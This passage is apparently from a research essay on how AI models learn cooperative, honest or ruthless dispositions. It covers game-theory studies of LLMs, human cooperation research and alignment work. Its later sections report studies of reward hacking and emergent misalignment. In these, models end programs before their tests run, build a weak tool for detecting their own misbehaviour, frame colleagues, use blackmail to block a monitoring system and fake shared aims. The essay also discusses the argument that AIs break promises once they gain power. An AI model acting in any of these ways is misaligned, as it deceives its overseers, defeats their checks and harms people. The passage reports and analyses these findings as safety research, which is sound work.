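This is evidence against the idea that these models choose only by their own expected points. It doesn't rule out narrow consequentialism, because a model might aim for equal outcomes and use the other player's past moves to predict the next one. An experimenter could test this by telling the model that a coin toss will decide the other player's last move. Past moves then predict nothing, so a model that chooses only by outcomes should treat a loyal partner and a treacherous one alike. If it still cooperates with the loyal one and defects against the other, past moves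 affect its choice directly.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of the ninth rounds and in none of the last rounds. This is the best response to tit-for-tat, because cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns 32 points, while cooperating to the end earns 30. Gemini 3.1 Pro also never cooperated in the last round. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 behaved almost the same way, so the pattern isn't limited to Google's models.

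A narrow consequentialist would behave like this, but so would a model that had learned from a textbook to defect in the last round. It would help to test the model with payoffs that make last-round defection lose points, or against an opponent that plainly cooperates whatever happens. Defecting against that opponent from the start earns 50 points, compared with 32 for defecting only in the last round, so a narrow consequentialist that recognised the opponent would stop cooperating long before the last round.

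A low rate of cooperation doesn't by itself show that a model is calculating results. GPT-5 Nano looks the most ruthless, but it is a poor consequentialist, because defecting in every round against tit-for-tat earns 14 points, less than half of what Gemini's pattern earns. Its play resembles a habit of applying the advice for a single-round game in every round. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated more often after the other player defected (22 percent of rounds) than after the other player cooperated (14 percent), which rewards others for exploiting it.

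### Do training pipelines explain the differences?

Affonso suggests that the models have similar strategic skill because they were pretrained on similar text, and different attitudes to cooperation because each company post-trains its models differently. This fits the persona selection model well, since post-training could be selecting different characters from a similar set learned in pretraining.

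The best support comes from nine larger models that played against the same scripted opponents. Anthropic's four models cooperated in 69 to 71.5 percent of rounds, while the five from OpenAI and Google each cooperated in at most 56.2 percent.

The other sixteen models, most of them cheaper, also played against one another, and in that group the companies rank differently. Google's Gemini 3 Flash cooperated most, at 56.8 percent, while Anthropic's two Haiku models cooperated about 40 percent of the time. It's unclear how much of the gap between Anthropic's larger and smaller models comes from the models and how much from their opponents. The same problem affects the range of 1.5 to 71.5 percent, because the models at its two ends faced different sets of opponents.

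Cooperation rates also vary much more within OpenAI and Google than between them. OpenAI's eight models ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 percent, with an average of 28, and Google's six ranged from 8.3 to 56.8 percent, with an average of 32. Closely related models can differ a lot even against the same opponents. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 56 percent of rounds and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 36, while GPT-5.3 cooperated in 23 percent and GPT-5.4 in 48. The larger models played each combination of game and opponent only once, so these figures are rough, but gaps of 20 points or more are probably not just chance.

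Training must have produced these gaps, since a model has no other source of habits. But we can't tell from the survey whether the cause was the text, the model's size, the reward or the examples of good conduct, because companies change many of these at once. Affonso acknowledges that he can't identify the mechanism from observational data.

A proper test of whether post-training caused the differences in the survey would give copies of one pretrained model different post-training, then have them all play the same games against the same opponents. The Advantage Alignment experiments, where changing the training method changed how models treated their partners, come closest. They show that post-training can produce such differences, but not that it produced the ones in the survey.

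### Models and people in the same bargaining game

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people. In the study, 216 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everybody, but each player had a private value between 10 cents and a dollar for every other colour. The game lasted nine turns, and players rotated in proposing a swap, which the other two could accept or decline. The people kept their gains in real money.

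The researchers then replayed the games with groups of language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with groups of programs written for this game. Each program kept track of what the others' chips were probably worth to them, assumed that the others would accept any trade that left them better off, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain. The program was by design a narrow consequentialist in these trades.

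The programs gained the most, reaching 74 percent of the largest possible total gain in the simplest version of the game. The programs typically asked for more chips than they gave, and the other players often declined. People mostly proposed swapping about equal numbers of chips, even though the chips often differed in value. GPT-4o gained about as much as people did, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gained less.

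The language models bargained differently from both the people and the programs. They often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and the other players usually accepted. Many of their proposals lowered the combined value of the players' chips. Qian and colleagues call this a concessionary posture. It could come from training to be helpful, which might favour an accommodating character over a typical human bargainer. But some of it was probably poor arithmetic, and the models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about more capable ones.

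The programs' success is also weak evidence of how narrow consequentialists would do among people, because the programs played only against copies of themselves, which never declined a trade out of indignation. They assumed that others accept any gain, so against responders who refuse profitable but lopsided deals, they would have lost trades they expected to make.

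## How people acquire the same habits, and how far the comparison holds

A person who turns down 1 unit out of 10 usually does it in anger, without working out what they will lose by refusing. Such habits have two main explanations. Anger, guilt and a sense of honour may have evolved because they helped our ancestors deal with one another. People also learn from daily life which conduct usually benefits them, and then keep to it in situations where it doesn't. AI training resembles both processes in some ways, so people on both sides of the dispute about AI argue from the human case.

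### Emotions that work as commitments

The economist Robert Frank proposed in the 1980s that moral feelings bind people to conduct that would otherwise be irrational. Akdeniz and Van Veelen (2021) defend this idea in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* and think researchers have neglected it. In the ultimatum game, people known to be hot-tempered get better offers. Their anger works like throwing the steering wheel out of the window in Chicken, because it takes away the option of calmly accepting a low offer.

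Guilt can benefit people in a similar way. Suppose an investor can give 4 units of money to a trustee, the money triples to 12, and the trustee decides how much to return. A trustee without guilt keeps all 12, while a guilt-prone trustee returns 6 and keeps 6. If investors trust guilt-prone trustees with probability *v* and others with probability *u*, guilt-prone trustees earn 6*v* on average and the others earn 12*u*. Guilt-prone trustees therefore earn more if investors are more than twice as likely to trust them.

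If investors can't tell the two kinds of people apart, *v* equals *u*, and guilt just costs a trustee half her income. Akdeniz and Van Veelen therefore hold that commitment can evolve only if others can tell who is committed.

The theory predicts harmful habits as well as good ones. In the ultimatum game, committing to refuse low offers merely wins the responder a larger share of a fixed sum, and Akdeniz and Van Veelen point out that even commitments that harm everyone can evolve. The mechanism that makes people keep promises also makes them take revenge. An AI system that acquired the full set of human commitments would therefore be more trustworthy and more likely to carry out its threats.

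Many researchers instead explain one-off cooperation by saying that our ancestors nearly always met the same people again, so it wasn't worth telling the exceptions apart. Akdeniz and Van Veelen object that our ancestors would have done better with the simple strategy of defecting at first and cooperating only once a partner turned up again. People also adjust quite accurately to how likely another meeting is. Other apes live in groups with similar family ties and repeated encounters, but they haven't evolved similar moral feelings. Akdeniz and Van Veelen think the difference is that humans rely on plans in which one person has to act before another, which creates openings for opportunists.

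Evolution can favour a temper that loses a person money if it also brings better offers, because natural selection acts on how many descendants the person leaves over a whole life, and both effects count towards that. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a system act by act, so it can miss this kind of benefit, as it did with the seller in Bell and colleagues' analysis.

### Cooperation learned in twenty minutes

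David Rand and colleagues have a different explanation, the *social heuristics hypothesis*. They argue that behavior that regularly benefits a person in daily life becomes an intuitive default, which the person also applies in unusual situations. Someone who stops to think may notice that the situation is different and override the default. In rich countries, cooperating usually benefits the person who does it, so people there tend to cooperate even with a stranger they will never meet again.

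Peysakhovich and Rand, in *Habits of Virtue* (2016), tested this by creating two laboratory environments. They had 96 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money with a series of partners. In both environments, partners who both cooperated got 4 units each, and partners who both defected got 1 each.

- In the cooperative environment, a lone defector got 5, and after each round there was a 7 in 8 chance of another round with the same partner.
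- In the uncooperative environment, a lone defector got 6, and the chance of another round was 1 in 8.

If half of a player's partners play tit-for-tat and half always defect, tit-for-tat earns an average of 19.5 units per game in the cooperative environment, while always defecting earns 10. In the uncooperative environment, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 units immediately and loses less than half a unit, on average, in later rounds, so cooperation can't last. People learned to act accordingly, cooperating in about 71 percent of their moves in the first environment and 15 percent in the second.

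Everyone then played a set of anonymous one-shot games without knowing how their new partners had played before. Peysakhovich and Rand had varied the starting money so that the cooperative group didn't begin these games with more.

| Decision | After the cooperative environment | After the uncooperative environment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of own money given to a passive stranger | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| Share of own money paid into a group fund | 39.5% | 26.2% |
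| Share of entrusted money returned | 33.7% | 22.1% |
| People who entrusted their money to a partner | 54.6% | 46.2% (difference not significant) |
| Average ultimatum offer | 38.3% | 35.0% |
| Lowest ultimatum offer people would accept | 21.5% | 25.6% (difference not significant) |

The gifts are the most telling result, because the stranger can neither return the favour nor punish a mean giver. But the laboratory experiment had only six sessions, and people in the same session influenced one another, so an online version with 237 people is important support. In that version, the strangers hadn't taken part in the first stage, and people gave them 27.4 percent after having cooperative partners and 16.5 percent after having uncooperative ones.

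Practice in cooperating had a much smaller effect on bargaining. It raised ultimatum offers by about 3 percentage points but did not clearly change which offers people would refuse. If AI systems learn in a similar way, a developer who wants a negotiator that shares fairly and also resists exploitation will probably have to train for both.

Peysakhovich and Rand also looked at whether people who think harder are less affected. They gave everyone three trick questions. In one, a patch of mould doubles daily and covers a loaf in 12 days, and people had to say when it covers half the loaf. The tempting answer is 6 days, but the correct one is 11. Among the 65 people who got at least one question wrong, the cooperative environment raised transfers by 16 percentage points. Among the 31 who got all three right, it had no significant effect. This fits the hypothesis, although 31 people are too few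 to rule out a modest effect. Experiments that hurry or distract people to make them rely on intuition have had mixed results.

A second experiment, with 122 people, let bystanders pay to punish players who hadn't wronged them. Bystanders from the cooperative environment spent about a quarter more on punishing players who had been as selfish as possible. Peysakhovich and Rand take this as evidence that people had absorbed a norm about how everyone should behave. A habit of cooperating wouldn't explain the result, because people who cooperate more don't generally punish more.

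Such lessons can fade quickly. Peysakhovich and Rand discuss two earlier studies in which the rules changed partway through from favouring cooperation to favouring defection. Some cooperation carried over into the first decisions after the change but soon fell to a very low level. A short-lived habit can still have lasting effects when several outcomes are stable, because it may determine which one a group settles into. Peysakhovich and Rand's own experiment also had no neutral group, so we can't tell whether one environment made people kinder or the other made them meaner.

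### Offers in fifteen societies

Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies (*"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, 2005). Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to somewhat more than half, and tended to be higher where people traded more in markets. We would expect this from the social heuristics hypothesis, because people who regularly trade with strangers get practice in finding terms that the other side will accept.

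The link is only a correlation, and trade may develop more easily among people who already deal fairly. Peysakhovich and Rand's random assignment shows that the rules people play under can cause such differences, but not that markets caused the ones seen here. They also cite an experiment by Herz and Taubinsky in which experience of a fiercely competitive market made people care less about fairness in the ultimatum game, and the effect lasted. So it isn't enough to know that a person or an AI system learned by trading; we also need to know whether fair offers were rewarded in that trade.

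### Agents that learn a group's generosity

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI system could learn such differences between groups of people by watching them. It used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain people's conduct, rather than learning conduct from a reward.

Three hundred people in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, played a game about cooking onion soup. Each participant's kitchen had onions close to the stove, while the player next door had to walk much further to get them. Participants could pass onions next door, but this took time away from making their own soup. In the first round, Latino participants passed 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants passed 0.14. The gap is about 0.4 standard deviations, so the two groups overlapped a great deal.

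The agent trained on the Latino participants' play valued sharing more, relative to cooking, than the agent trained on the White participants' play. This was still true in six new kitchens with different distances, without further training. Oliveira and colleagues then gave the agents a different problem, in which each could keep its money or donate some to a poorer agent. The agent with values learned from the Latino participants donated more often.

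This is good evidence that an agent can learn a group's average generosity and apply it in a slightly different game. The donation result is weaker evidence, because the researchers did the hardest part of the transfer themselves when they decided by hand that "other agent has onion" should count as a case of "other agent has the resource". We still don't know whether a system would generalise by making such connections on its own.

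The agents were also generous because they chose actions for their expected total reward, not out of habit, and that reward depended on things like who was holding an onion. An agent like this can be a narrow consequentialist that happens to value other agents' success. The people differed in at least one respect, since those who received help in the second round shared more in the third, while those who received none carried on as before. A reward that depends only on where the onions are can't include gratitude for earlier help.

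### What cold weather can teach

In a published conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the blogger Scott Alexander described a common view of upbringing. In this view, parents punish a child for stealing, and the child learns some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing". A few people learn only the second lesson, but most develop a real aversion to stealing. Alexander asked why an AI wouldn't do the same.

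Yudkowsky replied with an example about fur. Some animals grow a thicker coat in cold weather. The cold triggers this growth, but the instructions for making fur are in the animal, and another kind of animal might not grow a coat in the same conditions. An animal that grows fur in response to cold needs more built-in machinery than one that always grows it. Yudkowsky thinks a good upbringing similarly works on children because humans have the built-in machinery for kindness. The same treatment might produce something different in another kind of learner.

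He gave two pieces of evidence about people. The first is that the Soviet Union tried to raise a new kind of human being and failed. The second is that people solve certain logic puzzles better when the puzzle is about catching a cheat than when an equivalent one is about letters and numbers. Psychologists usually explain this by a built-in ability to detect cheats. The Soviet example is weak evidence because so much else was going on at the time. The puzzles are better evidence, but they show that people have an ability to notice cheating, not that a child needs a special ability in order to learn a rule against it.

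Alexander offered a rival explanation. A five-year-old is bad at judging when he will get caught. Suppose a stolen biscuit is worth 1 to him, punishment is worth −3, and his parents catch him nine times out of ten when he thinks he is safe. Stealing when he thinks he is safe is then worth −1.7 on average, so he learns never to steal. Because he has stopped, he never finds out that he could get away with it at fifteen. Yudkowsky accepted that something like this might happen with an arbitrary rule, such as never pressing a red button, but not with stealing, because he thinks humans have plenty of built-in mental equipment for that.

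Even if Alexander is wrong about children, his explanation could apply to AI. A weak system whose lies nearly always fail might learn a flat rule against lying. It would then rarely lie again, so training would give it few chances to discover when lying works. But this protection works best for a system that learns by trial and error, because a planner could predict that a lie would succeed without ever having told one.

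Yudkowsky also thinks that evolution and AI training lead to different solutions. He roughly estimates that the genetic instructions for wiring a human brain take up 7.5 megabytes. Evolution had to fit everything innate into that space, one small change at a time, mostly by reusing what was already there. Our ancestors already predicted other people by imagining themselves in their place. A small addition let them feel some of what they imagined, as when we wince at someone else dropping a rock on his foot. AI training adjusts a far larger network directly, so it doesn't have to arrive at the same solution.

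By the end of this exchange, Alexander thought he had been confusing two kinds of learning. Evolution produces human learners, who then learn during childhood by a different method, whereas in AI a single process both produces the learner and teaches it.

Language models complicate this picture because they have read many descriptions of honest people before anyone rewards them for honesty. Yudkowsky would disagree with Marks and colleagues about whether a model can use those descriptions to become honest itself.

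### Whether honour is a shortcut

Yudkowsky and Soares apply similar reasoning to promises in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book. Keeping promises helps people because a good reputation brings later deals. But these benefits lie far in the future, and natural selection had difficulty producing people who keep only the promises that affect their reputation. A general distaste for lying and cheating was easier to evolve. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI training will produce the same distaste. They expect a capable AI to get the practical benefits of honour without having a sense of honour, and to break a promise once keeping it no longer helps.

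They add that human honour is unreliable when power is very unequal. European colonists broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist, and people who rise to power often betray their backers. They are considering a promise that a young AI makes to humanity before it becomes superintelligent, after which the gap in power would be far larger than in these human cases.

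The shortcut explanation of honour conflicts with Frank's. If honour only saves people from having to work out what a reputation is worth, then an AI that is good at such calculations can do without it. On Frank's account, people trust an honourable person because they can see that she won't make that calculation. Greater intelligence doesn't remove this advantage, as long as her partners can still recognise her honour. The shortcut explanation also relies on repeated encounters, so Akdeniz and Van Veelen's objections to explaining one-off cooperation that way count against it. If Frank's account is closer to the truth, the prospects for honourable AI depend heavily on how well its partners can recognise its honour.

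Yudkowsky and Soares think that people can't see enough of what happens inside an AI's network to judge its promises. They compare people in this position to a used-car buyer who knows nothing about cars. If a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing and the price is $8,000, the buyer should accept only if the chance that the car works is above 80 percent. But a dishonest seller who notices the buyer's ignorance will bring out a broken car.

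AI systems that could read each other's code might do better. The institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work designed a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if their code is written differently. So keeping one's word could be worthwhile among AI systems even if it isn't between AI systems and people.

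Yudkowsky and Soares concede that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if training has made them talk like honourable people and that character still controls much of what they do. They expect this to fail in a superintelligence, which might feel no more bound by its earlier promises than an adult does by a promise made at age four. Their argument therefore gives little reason not to trust a present-day AI negotiator with an ordinary contract.

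Byrnes objects that reinforcement learning has no counterpart to human social instincts unless programmers supply one. But he also points out, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, that language models can imitate in a way that people can't. A model's prediction of the next word can directly become its own next word, whereas a child who predicts what her mother will say must still work out how to move her own mouth to say it. A language model can therefore copy human behavior without the instincts that led people to behave that way. The missing instincts are a bigger problem for systems that learn mainly from reward.

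### Which differences matter in new situations

| | A person | An AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | People with similar emotions, who can often tell when someone is angry or ashamed | People, scripted programs, other models or copies of itself, some of which can predict it very well and others hardly at all |
| Sanctions | Anger, gossip, lost friends and punishment, as well as the person's own guilt | Lower reward for whatever bad conduct the scoring detects |
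| Repetition | Years of dealings with many of the same people | Whatever the developers set up, from single games to long series |
| Innate equipment | Emotions and instincts that evolved before birth | The network's design and, in language models, what pretraining has left there |
| Learning after training | Continues throughout life | Often limited to what the system picks up within a conversation, unless developers train it again |

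An AI system's bargaining partners, and whether it deals with them repeatedly, mainly affect which habits earn reward during training, and developers can change both. For example, they could let partners see a negotiator's past conduct, so that a reputation for keeping promises earns reward.

Sanctions and innate traits have more influence on how a learner behaves in other situations, because together they determine which lesson it draws. Guilt is a punishment that people feel even when nobody discovers their lie. Without an equivalent, whether an AI learns not to lie or only not to get caught depends more on the traits it already has, such as an honest character from pretraining.

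People keep learning, so they drop a habit of cooperating within a few rounds of a game when it stops benefiting them. A model whose connections no longer change can keep the same habit through millions of conversations, which is good if the habit is honesty but bad if it is giving in to threats. Such a model may also fail to grow wiser in the way people do. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not the learning in between, at least if the subject is missing from its training data. By the same reasoning, a model might convincingly portray a merchant who has learned from being cheated without learning much when it is cheated itself.

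A model can still override a habit by reasoning, as the 31 more reflective participants in Peysakhovich and Rand's study seem to have done. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, which may make them more like those participants than like the 65 less reflective ones. To test this, researchers could train separate copies of a model in the two environments from *Habits of Virtue*, then give them the one-shot games with and without a chance to reason first. If the comparison with people holds, the copies should differ most when they answer without reasoning.

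## Whether a disposition learned in one setting carries over to others

In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin at the far right end. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on this game, rewarding them only for collecting the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents could still jump over pits and dodge monsters, but they often used these skills to run past the coin to the end of the level.

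As with the red doors in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes, training couldn't separate the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the level, because the coin was always at the end. Something else determined which goal the agent learned, perhaps that the end of a level is easier for a network to recognise than a coin. The agent learned to go for the coin much more reliably when the researchers moved it in even a small share of the training levels.

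The same thing can happen in bargaining. If a negotiator trains only with partners who did half the work, an equal split and a split by contribution are identical. We can tell which rule it learned only when it meets a partner who did most of the work.

### From one game to another

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained a small language model, Gemma2-2b, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and then tested it on four other games. They added moral rewards to the usual points. One version of the model lost reward whenever it defected against a partner who had just cooperated. Another, utilitarian version earned the two players' combined points.

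The norms mostly carried over to the new games. But the utilitarian model cooperated even in a game where both players score most if both defect. Cooperating had always raised the combined score in training, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to raise the combined score. Or it may have been too weak to work out the new payoffs.

Swapping the labels of the two actions also changed the model's behaviour, so part of what it had learned was tied to a label rather than to what the action does. We would expect this if training mostly produces habits tied to particular situations.

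*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games were so similar to the training game, and the training so long, that the results hardly prove generalisation. The objection seems fair, since all five games give two players a choice between two actions with known payoffs. A model that applies a norm across these games might still not apply it when negotiating a lease.

*Pedagogical Games* tested transfer between less similar settings. It trained models on games that used only numbers, without any moral language, then tested them in interactive environments with unrelated subject matter. Harmful actions fell by up to 35 percent, but only when the training game was a repeated public goods game and the environment's complexity suited the model's ability. Training on two-player reciprocity games had no such effect.

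In a public goods game, each player decides how much to pay into a common fund, which grows and is then shared equally. Suppose four players start with 10 units each and the fund doubles. Each unit paid in becomes two, so every player, including the payer, receives half a unit. The payer therefore loses half a unit, while the other three gain one and a half between them. If all four pay in everything, each ends up with 20.

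The difference may arise because a player can do well in a reciprocity game by playing tit-for-tat, which doesn't help when there is no partner to copy. A public goods game requires players to help several people at once, including some who have given nothing, which is closer to avoiding harm in general. If this explanation is right, the models that learned reciprocity through Advantage Alignment may not be much kinder outside such games.

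### Teaching a model how to value outcomes

The models in these experiments learned from rewards for their moves. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, instead trained GPT-4o on worked examples. They wrote down what an agent should value and solved for its best strategy in three simple games: a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, a trust game and an ultimatum game. The examples included both the reasoning and the answers.

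One version of the model learned to maximise its own payoff. The other learned the preferences of *homo moralis*, who also asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Economists usually write these preferences as

U = (1 − κ) × π(*x*, *y*) + κ × π(*x*, *x*)

where π(*x*, *y*) is the player's payoff from doing *x* while the other does *y*, and κ is the weight on the moral question. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, against a partner who is certain to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 − 4κ, because a lone defector gets 5 but two defectors get only 1 each. *Homo moralis* therefore cooperates if κ is above one half. It is not a narrow consequentialist, because it gives weight to a result, both players defecting, that it doesn't expect to happen.

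Lu and colleagues then gave the models dilemmas about self-driving cars. Both trained versions endorsed cars that save the most lives, even if that means sacrificing their passengers. The self-interested version became less willing to buy such a car when its own family would be riding in it, while the moral version gave the same answer whoever the passengers were. This transfer is more impressive than one between two payoff tables, since the models had to work out what self-interest or consistency meant in a new subject. But the dilemmas only tested what the models said they would buy, which is easier to change than what a model does when something is at stake.

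In another test, the models set prices as one of two competing sellers. The competitive price here is the one at which neither seller would gain by changing only its own price.

| Model | Instructions that hint at collusion | Instructions that stress competition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without the extra training | Highest, close to a monopolist's price | Slightly above the competitive price |
| Self-interested version | Moderately above the competitive price | At the competitive price |
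| Moral version | Above the competitive price, but lowest of the three | Well below the competitive price |

The *homo moralis* formula predicts that a moral seller will collude more readily than a self-interested one, yet the model trained on it colluded less. A seller following the formula considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price. It should therefore want a high price, since both sellers earn more at the monopoly price than when they compete. Lu and colleagues suggest that moral preferences may lead to more competitive behaviour, but the formula includes only the sellers' payoffs. It seems more likely that the model learned a broader idea of morality from the examples, one that includes customers.

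The original GPT-4o cooperated too readily in the simple games and responded little to incentives. It also set prices closest to the monopoly level, which would make sense if its habit of cooperating extended to the other seller at the customers' expense. Training a model to cooperate with whoever it deals with may also make it more likely to collude with other sellers.

### When bad conduct spreads

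Betley and colleagues found much wider transfer in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned language models on examples in which a user asks for help with code and the reply contains an undisclosed security hole. The resulting models gave harmful or deceptive answers in conversations unrelated to code. The term *emergent misalignment* now refers to broad bad conduct that appears after training on a narrow kind.

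Betley and colleagues also trained a model on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. That model didn't become broadly misaligned. The habit of writing insecure code would be much the same in both cases, but only unrequested insecure code implies that the writer is willing to harm the user.

Few developers would deliberately train a model on code with hidden security holes, but many train models on tasks with imperfect tests. A coding task might reward any program that passes its tests, and the model may find that it can end the program before the tests run, so no test fails. Earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend is called *reward hacking*.

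In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues from Anthropic and Redwood Research studied what happens when a model learns to cheat during training. They gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat, either in its instructions or through further training on artificial documents. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for its own models, choosing tasks where cheating worked.

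At the point in training when the model learned to cheat, other kinds of misconduct that nobody had rewarded also increased. The model reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with people who wanted to do harm, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for the study itself, it tried to sabotage the work by building a deliberately weak tool for detecting its own misbehaviour.

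The researchers then tried to repair the model with ordinary safety training, which rewards a model according to people's judgements of its answers. The training used chat-like conversations, and the model learned to behave well in them but continued to misbehave when it worked on tasks by itself. Its bad conduct had spread widely from a narrow source, but the good conduct it learned did not spread beyond the kind of situation where training had rewarded it. More varied safety training worked better.

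The blogger thezvi reports in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* that removing the examples of cheating from the training data didn't help, apparently because the model could still learn enough of the same lesson from the remaining examples. Closing the loopholes so that cheating never worked did help. When cheating worked only half the time, the harm was roughly half as large, so developers benefit from closing each loophole even if some remain.

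The study shows what may happen once a model has learned such cheats. It doesn't measure how often a model would discover them by itself, because this model had received hints about cheating before training.

### Repeating the experiment with open models

Outsiders can't check this result on Claude, because Anthropic keeps the model's weights and most details of its training private. In March 2026 a team at the UK AI Security Institute reported trying to reproduce the result with openly available models. They used two sizes of Olmo, a family whose developers publish the whole training process, and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

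The models solved programming problems on which three cheats worked. When the instructions described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat in most runs. In another version, the models learned about the cheats only from about 70,000 artificial documents. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, but both GPT-OSS models did not.

Broad misconduct was much less consistent. The institute's overall score is the average rate of misaligned responses over six tests. In one test, the model works as an assistant at a trading firm and learns that the firm will expand its AI programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. The model can then fabricate the evidence. This test accounts for most of the score in the runs with artificial documents.

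| Run | Overall score | Framing a colleague | Average of the other five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo-7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo-32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo-32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

The highest score, 14.8 percent, came from a run that accidentally combined the documents and the instructions. In that run, too, the model framed its colleague most of the time (71 percent). The larger GPT-OSS model became less misaligned with the same combination.

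One model framed a colleague in 65 percent of trials, which is alarming, particularly for bargaining, because the test measures whether a model will hurt somebody to gain influence. But doing this is different from having become bad in general. Even the evidence that cheating caused the misconduct is fairly weak in that run, because a model trained the same way, but without cheats that worked, also drifted somewhat towards misconduct.

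The results may have been so much weaker than Anthropic's because the open models memorised three tricks instead of learning to look for loopholes. Some of them wrote out an honest attempt at the problem and then cheated without having mentioned the cheat. When another researcher deleted the written reasoning from one of these models, it still cheated in all 20 trials. If a model cheats this automatically, the cheating may do little to shape its concept of what kind of agent it is.

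The institute's team suspected that the training penalty for departing from the starting model encouraged this. In one comparison, a larger penalty led to more cheating that the written reasoning didn't mention. But the penalty can't explain everything, because in the runs with instructions, Olmo-7B scored 4.0 percent without it and 4.3 percent with it.

Another possibility is that these models are less prone to emergent misalignment. When the team trained Olmo-32B on Betley and colleagues' insecure code, its misalignment score also rose by only about 4 percentage points. The team had also stopped counting confused or meaningless answers as misaligned, which lowers scores especially for small models. The GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's post-training, which may have protected them.

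Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in another open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that a correct solution would fail. The models that learned to cheat soon did so nearly every time, and they became more misaligned than models trained on a version of the problems without loopholes.

Even here, much of the effect came from one scenario, in which the model can blackmail somebody to stop a system that would monitor it from being introduced. Without this scenario, the average misalignment score rose only from 0.265 to 0.298. Cheating therefore does spread to other misconduct in at least some models, but how far it spreads varies a lot, and Anthropic's result may be nearer the upper end.

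### Giving permission to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues stopped most of the spread by adding a sentence to the model's instructions during training that described cheating as acceptable. The model cheated as before, but it misbehaved much less in other settings. Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues had earlier used this method, called *inoculation prompting*, when training models on examples.

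Persona selection explains why permission might matter. Suppose a model gives 1 percent weight to a malicious character and 99 percent to a decent one. The malicious character cheats 90 percent of the time, with or without permission. The decent one cheats 5 percent of the time without permission and 90 percent of the time with it. If the model cheats without permission and training reinforces the cheating, the malicious character's weight rises to about 15 percent, because that character was 18 times as likely to cheat. If the model cheats with permission, the weight stays at 1 percent, because both characters were equally likely to cheat. These numbers are invented, and a real model sees thousands of such examples.

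The UK AI Security Institute didn't find this benefit. It trained Olmo-7B with six different instructions, ranging from forbidding cheating to asking for it. The model learned to cheat under all of them, and the versions given permission misbehaved most in the blackmail and framing scenarios. However, the Institute trained with each instruction only once, and the model showed so little broad misconduct to begin with that permission couldn't have reduced it much.

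Jose and Stastny trained five models under each condition and did find the benefit. During training, they told some of the models that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. Afterwards, these models cheated but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. This replication of Anthropic's result deserves more weight than the institute's test because it had more runs, although both open replications used few kinds of model.

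Giving a model permission to cheat has an obvious drawback. Oliver Habryka, a critic quoted by thezvi, points out that developers can't give this permission on tasks that really matter. One of the blog's readers added that developers who rely on this method for safety would have to permit every bad thing that training might reward. thezvi expects the method to work for now, but not fully for a sufficiently advanced system.

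According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common interventions can hide emergent misalignment rather than remove it, so that it appears only in particular contexts. A model could then pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a conversation resembles its training.

A developer might train a bargaining model against partners who bluff, and bluffing back will often earn more reward. It would probably be safer to tell the model that both sides have agreed to bluff as an exercise than to tell it to be honest and then reward it for lying. None of these studies tested this, and a model trained with the exercise instruction might also learn to treat real customers as opponents in an exercise.

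### A goal, a habit or a self-image

The experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues and by Jose and Stastny are good evidence that more than a desire for reward spread in these models. If reinforcement learning had taught them to seek reward by any means, that would explain their sabotage, because a weak detection tool makes it easier to keep cheating. But a permitted cheat earns exactly as much reward as a forbidden one, so training with permission to cheat should have produced the same ruthless pursuit of reward, and in these experiments it mostly didn't.

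Jose and Stastny also tested more directly for consequentialism by giving their models a broad set of moral questions and counting how often the answers relied on consequences. Learning to cheat didn't meaningfully change this rate in the original Llama model. They then trained a copy on about 19,000 artificial documents claiming that AI systems that cheat also tend to be consequentialists. When this copy learned to cheat, its answers became significantly more consequentialist. Training on the documents alone didn't have this effect.

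So a model can learn from text to connect cheating with consequentialism, and then act like a consequentialist when it starts to cheat. This resembles Kokotajlo's suggestion that an AI might pick up consequentialism from its surroundings. Developers therefore have a reason to care about how training text describes AI systems, including warnings that they will become ruthless.

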